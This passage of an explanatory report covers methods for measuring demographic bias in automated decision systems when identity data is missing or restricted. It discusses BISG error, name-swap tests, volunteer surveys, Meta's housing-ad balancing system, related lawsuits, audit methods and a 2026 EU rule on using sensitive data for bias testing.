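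These errors can be large in practice. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending where they biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) tested estimates on credit decisions where the true approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for white applicants. Most of the error came from overestimating Black applicants' approval rates, which could lead a lender to miss a real disparity.

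An employer that strips names and addresses from résumés would have to keep them elsewhere to use BISG. Measuring bias with BISG doesn't change anyone's score, unlike training on guessed groups, but the evaluation is no longer identity-blind.

### Invented cases, volunteers and outside auditors

Swap tests on invented résumés don't require knowing any real person's group. Their main flaw is that they miss gaps caused by proxies, as with Model C, the scorer that never received names or pronouns. A developer could swap hobbies and colleges as well as names, but would have to guess which proxies matter and how common they are among real applicants.

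Asking some applicants to volunteer their race or sex gives true labels for real people. The first source of error is the size of the sample. If $n_1$ people in one group and $n_2$ in the other respond, and their selection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the margin of error for the gap is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

If two groups have selection rates of 40% and 24%, the measured gap has a margin of error of plus or minus 13 points with 100 volunteers from each group, and 4 points with 1,000 from each. Even the larger sample could easily miss an improvement as small as DAFair's 2.4-point reduction in BERT's gender gap, although scoring the same people before and after the change would make the comparison more precise.

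A larger sample will not help if the volunteers are unrepresentative. Suppose the employer advances 24% of women, and 60% of the successful women answer its survey but only 30% of the rejected ones do. The success rate among the women who answer is then 39%. If men answer at the same rate whatever their result, the measured gap shrinks from 16 points to about one. The employer can prevent this error by asking before it decides, but applicants who fear discrimination may still decline to answer. Kallus and colleagues mention this fear as a reason health insurers lack data on race.

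An employer could also leave the identity data with an outside auditor. The employer would send each applicant's code number and result to the auditor, who would match them to the applicants' groups and return only the totals. If the auditor has complete and accurate labels, it can calculate the gap among those applicants directly instead of estimating it. The developer never learns any individual's group, but the auditor still depends on the employer to send the right results.

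### How ChatGPT responded to users' names

OpenAI used name swaps to study its own chatbot, which can remember a user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different first name. They tested six models with names associated with two genders and four races. Another language model then compared the responses, partly so that fewer people had to read private chats.

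The researchers found no significant difference in response quality by gender or race. Chatbots give varying answers even to the same user, so to measure stereotyping, the researchers counted how often a pair of responses fitted a harmful gender stereotype and subtracted how often a pair reversed it. The difference was below 0.1% for random English prompts. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and reached more than 2% when GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories. No other model averaged above 1% on any task. In the four models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

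The small overall rate is good evidence that the name alone rarely led to a stereotyped response, at least by gender. The evidence on race is weaker, because the grading model's ratings of racial stereotypes matched human ratings less closely. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect how ChatGPT responds to a user's dialect or choice of topics, because it changes only the name and not the message. The models are now two years old. The study also examined how a chatbot treats its own users, so it provides little evidence about how a model would rank job applicants.

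### Meta's system for balancing housing ads

Meta's advertising system, though not a chatbot, shows what can happen when a company measures outcomes by group in a deployed system. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads. Meta agreed to bring the race and gender mix of the people shown each ad closer to that of the eligible audience. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works and test it from outside.

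Meta uses the gender that users report and infers their race with BISG. For each ad, it calculates

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\right|.$$

If men and women should each receive half of the views but men receive 40%, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for individual users. The part that sets this adjustment receives the latest measurement of the ad's audience and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender. It is therefore blind to recorded identity, although the summary may contain proxies and the audience measurement relies on demographic information.

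Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. To test for racial skew, they built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. They had to estimate the eligible shares from the ads that used the system, so those ads may have been further from the target than they appear. An ad for a hair product went 60% to 65% to Black users without the system and 43% to 44% with it, and this result doesn't depend on the estimate.

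Achieving this balance reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% on average, and reaching the same number of people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black.

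The settlement's measure can also hide unequal access, because it counts views, not people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The outside reviewer would probably not notice, since it receives only totals that Meta has calculated and mostly checks the arithmetic. It doesn't run test ads or see what advertisers pay. Imana and colleagues found the costs and the weak results for job and credit ads by running their own test ads.

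### What lawsuits and investigations have found

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American lawsuits, settlements and official complaints about automated systems. Many of these ended in settlements or were still pending, so they are better evidence of what people alleged than of how biased the systems were.

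Records of identity make it easier to investigate bias and find the people it may have affected. In 2007, Allstate settled a claim that its credit-based pricing overcharged minority customers. It had no record of customers' race, so it could not notify the people who might have been affected. Mortgage lenders, however, must report applicants' race, so applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite research on racial gaps based on public data.

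A case against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, illustrates how a proxy can pass from one system to another. Rental applicants alleged that its scores relied on credit histories, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and gave too little weight to housing vouchers that guarantee the landlord part of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring. By contrast, New York's financial regulator analysed the lending model behind the Apple Card after complaints from women and found no unlawful discrimination.

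Chien and colleagues list five problems on which investigators need more help from researchers. One is missing group data, and another is finding an equally accurate model that discriminates less.

### What an auditor needs to show that a better model exists

Rejected applicants who sue over a large model can rarely afford to train a rival, and developers often refuse to share their models and data. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose that applicants should instead estimate what a model of that size could achieve. The applicants would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the developer used. They would then proceed as follows:

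1. Train a set of small models, with different penalties for a gap between the groups' average scores.
2. Plot each model's prediction error against its gap, and find the curve formed by the best combinations.
3. Repeat this with different model sizes and amounts of data, to learn how the curve moves as they increase.
4. Extend the curve to the size of the disputed model. If that model's error is well above the curve at the same gap, a less discriminatory model with similar accuracy should be possible.

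Cen and colleagues estimate that as few as seven small models could be enough. They derive a formula for the curve and report that the formula still fitted simulated data when their assumptions did not hold exactly. They don't know whether courts would accept this kind of evidence.

The method has two limits for identity-blind models. First, the auditor needs group labels to train the small models and measure their gaps. Second, the formula comes from a setting where models receive each person's group and the other features are unrelated to it. Without proxies, a model that never received the group would already have no gap in average scores. Cen and colleagues argue that this simplification should not affect the best models, but a curve for models that use race may show improvements that an employer could not lawfully make.

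### Europe's permission to use sensitive data for testing

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for developers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. It calls bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest". The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

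The new rule, published as *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, permits this use of sensitive data only when strictly necessary. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep that limit. An organisation must also restrict who can see the data, record its reasons for using it, and show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. A developer of a résumé scorer could reasonably argue that invented résumés are not enough, because they can miss score gaps between groups caused by details in real résumés that correlate with identity.

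Two other conditions make testing harder. The organisation must not let other parties access the data, so it seems an employer can't rely on this rule to send applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so it may have no data left to check a later version of the model.

The new rule doesn't require bias testing from the organisations it adds. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test for bias, but the same regulation postponed that duty. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements for systems such as hiring tools now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.

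### Whether measuring outcomes by race is itself suspect

American rules on collecting identity data vary by industry. Mortgage lenders must record race, but companies that offer car loans or credit cards generally may not ask for it, so regulators have relied on BISG. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Xin and colleagues report that insurance regulators in New York and Colorado have also considered letting companies test their models with inferred race.

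Critics of these measurements can extend Scalia's argument in *Ricci* to say that an employer that calculates a racial gap will feel pressure to close it, and may then choose a model for its racial results. Defenders reply that counting outcomes treats nobody differently, and can point to the 2000 federal ruling on the census.

The defenders have the better argument about measurement by itself. An employer that calculates a gap and changes nothing has not given any applicant an advantage because of race. But rejected applicants could still use the measurement against the employer, as evidence of a racial purpose if it then changes its model or of disparate impact if it doesn't.

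Some employers may therefore prefer not to know about a demographic gap, but ignorance offers little protection. A disparate-impact claim does not depend on whether the employer knew about the gap, and applicants who sue can try to measure it themselves.
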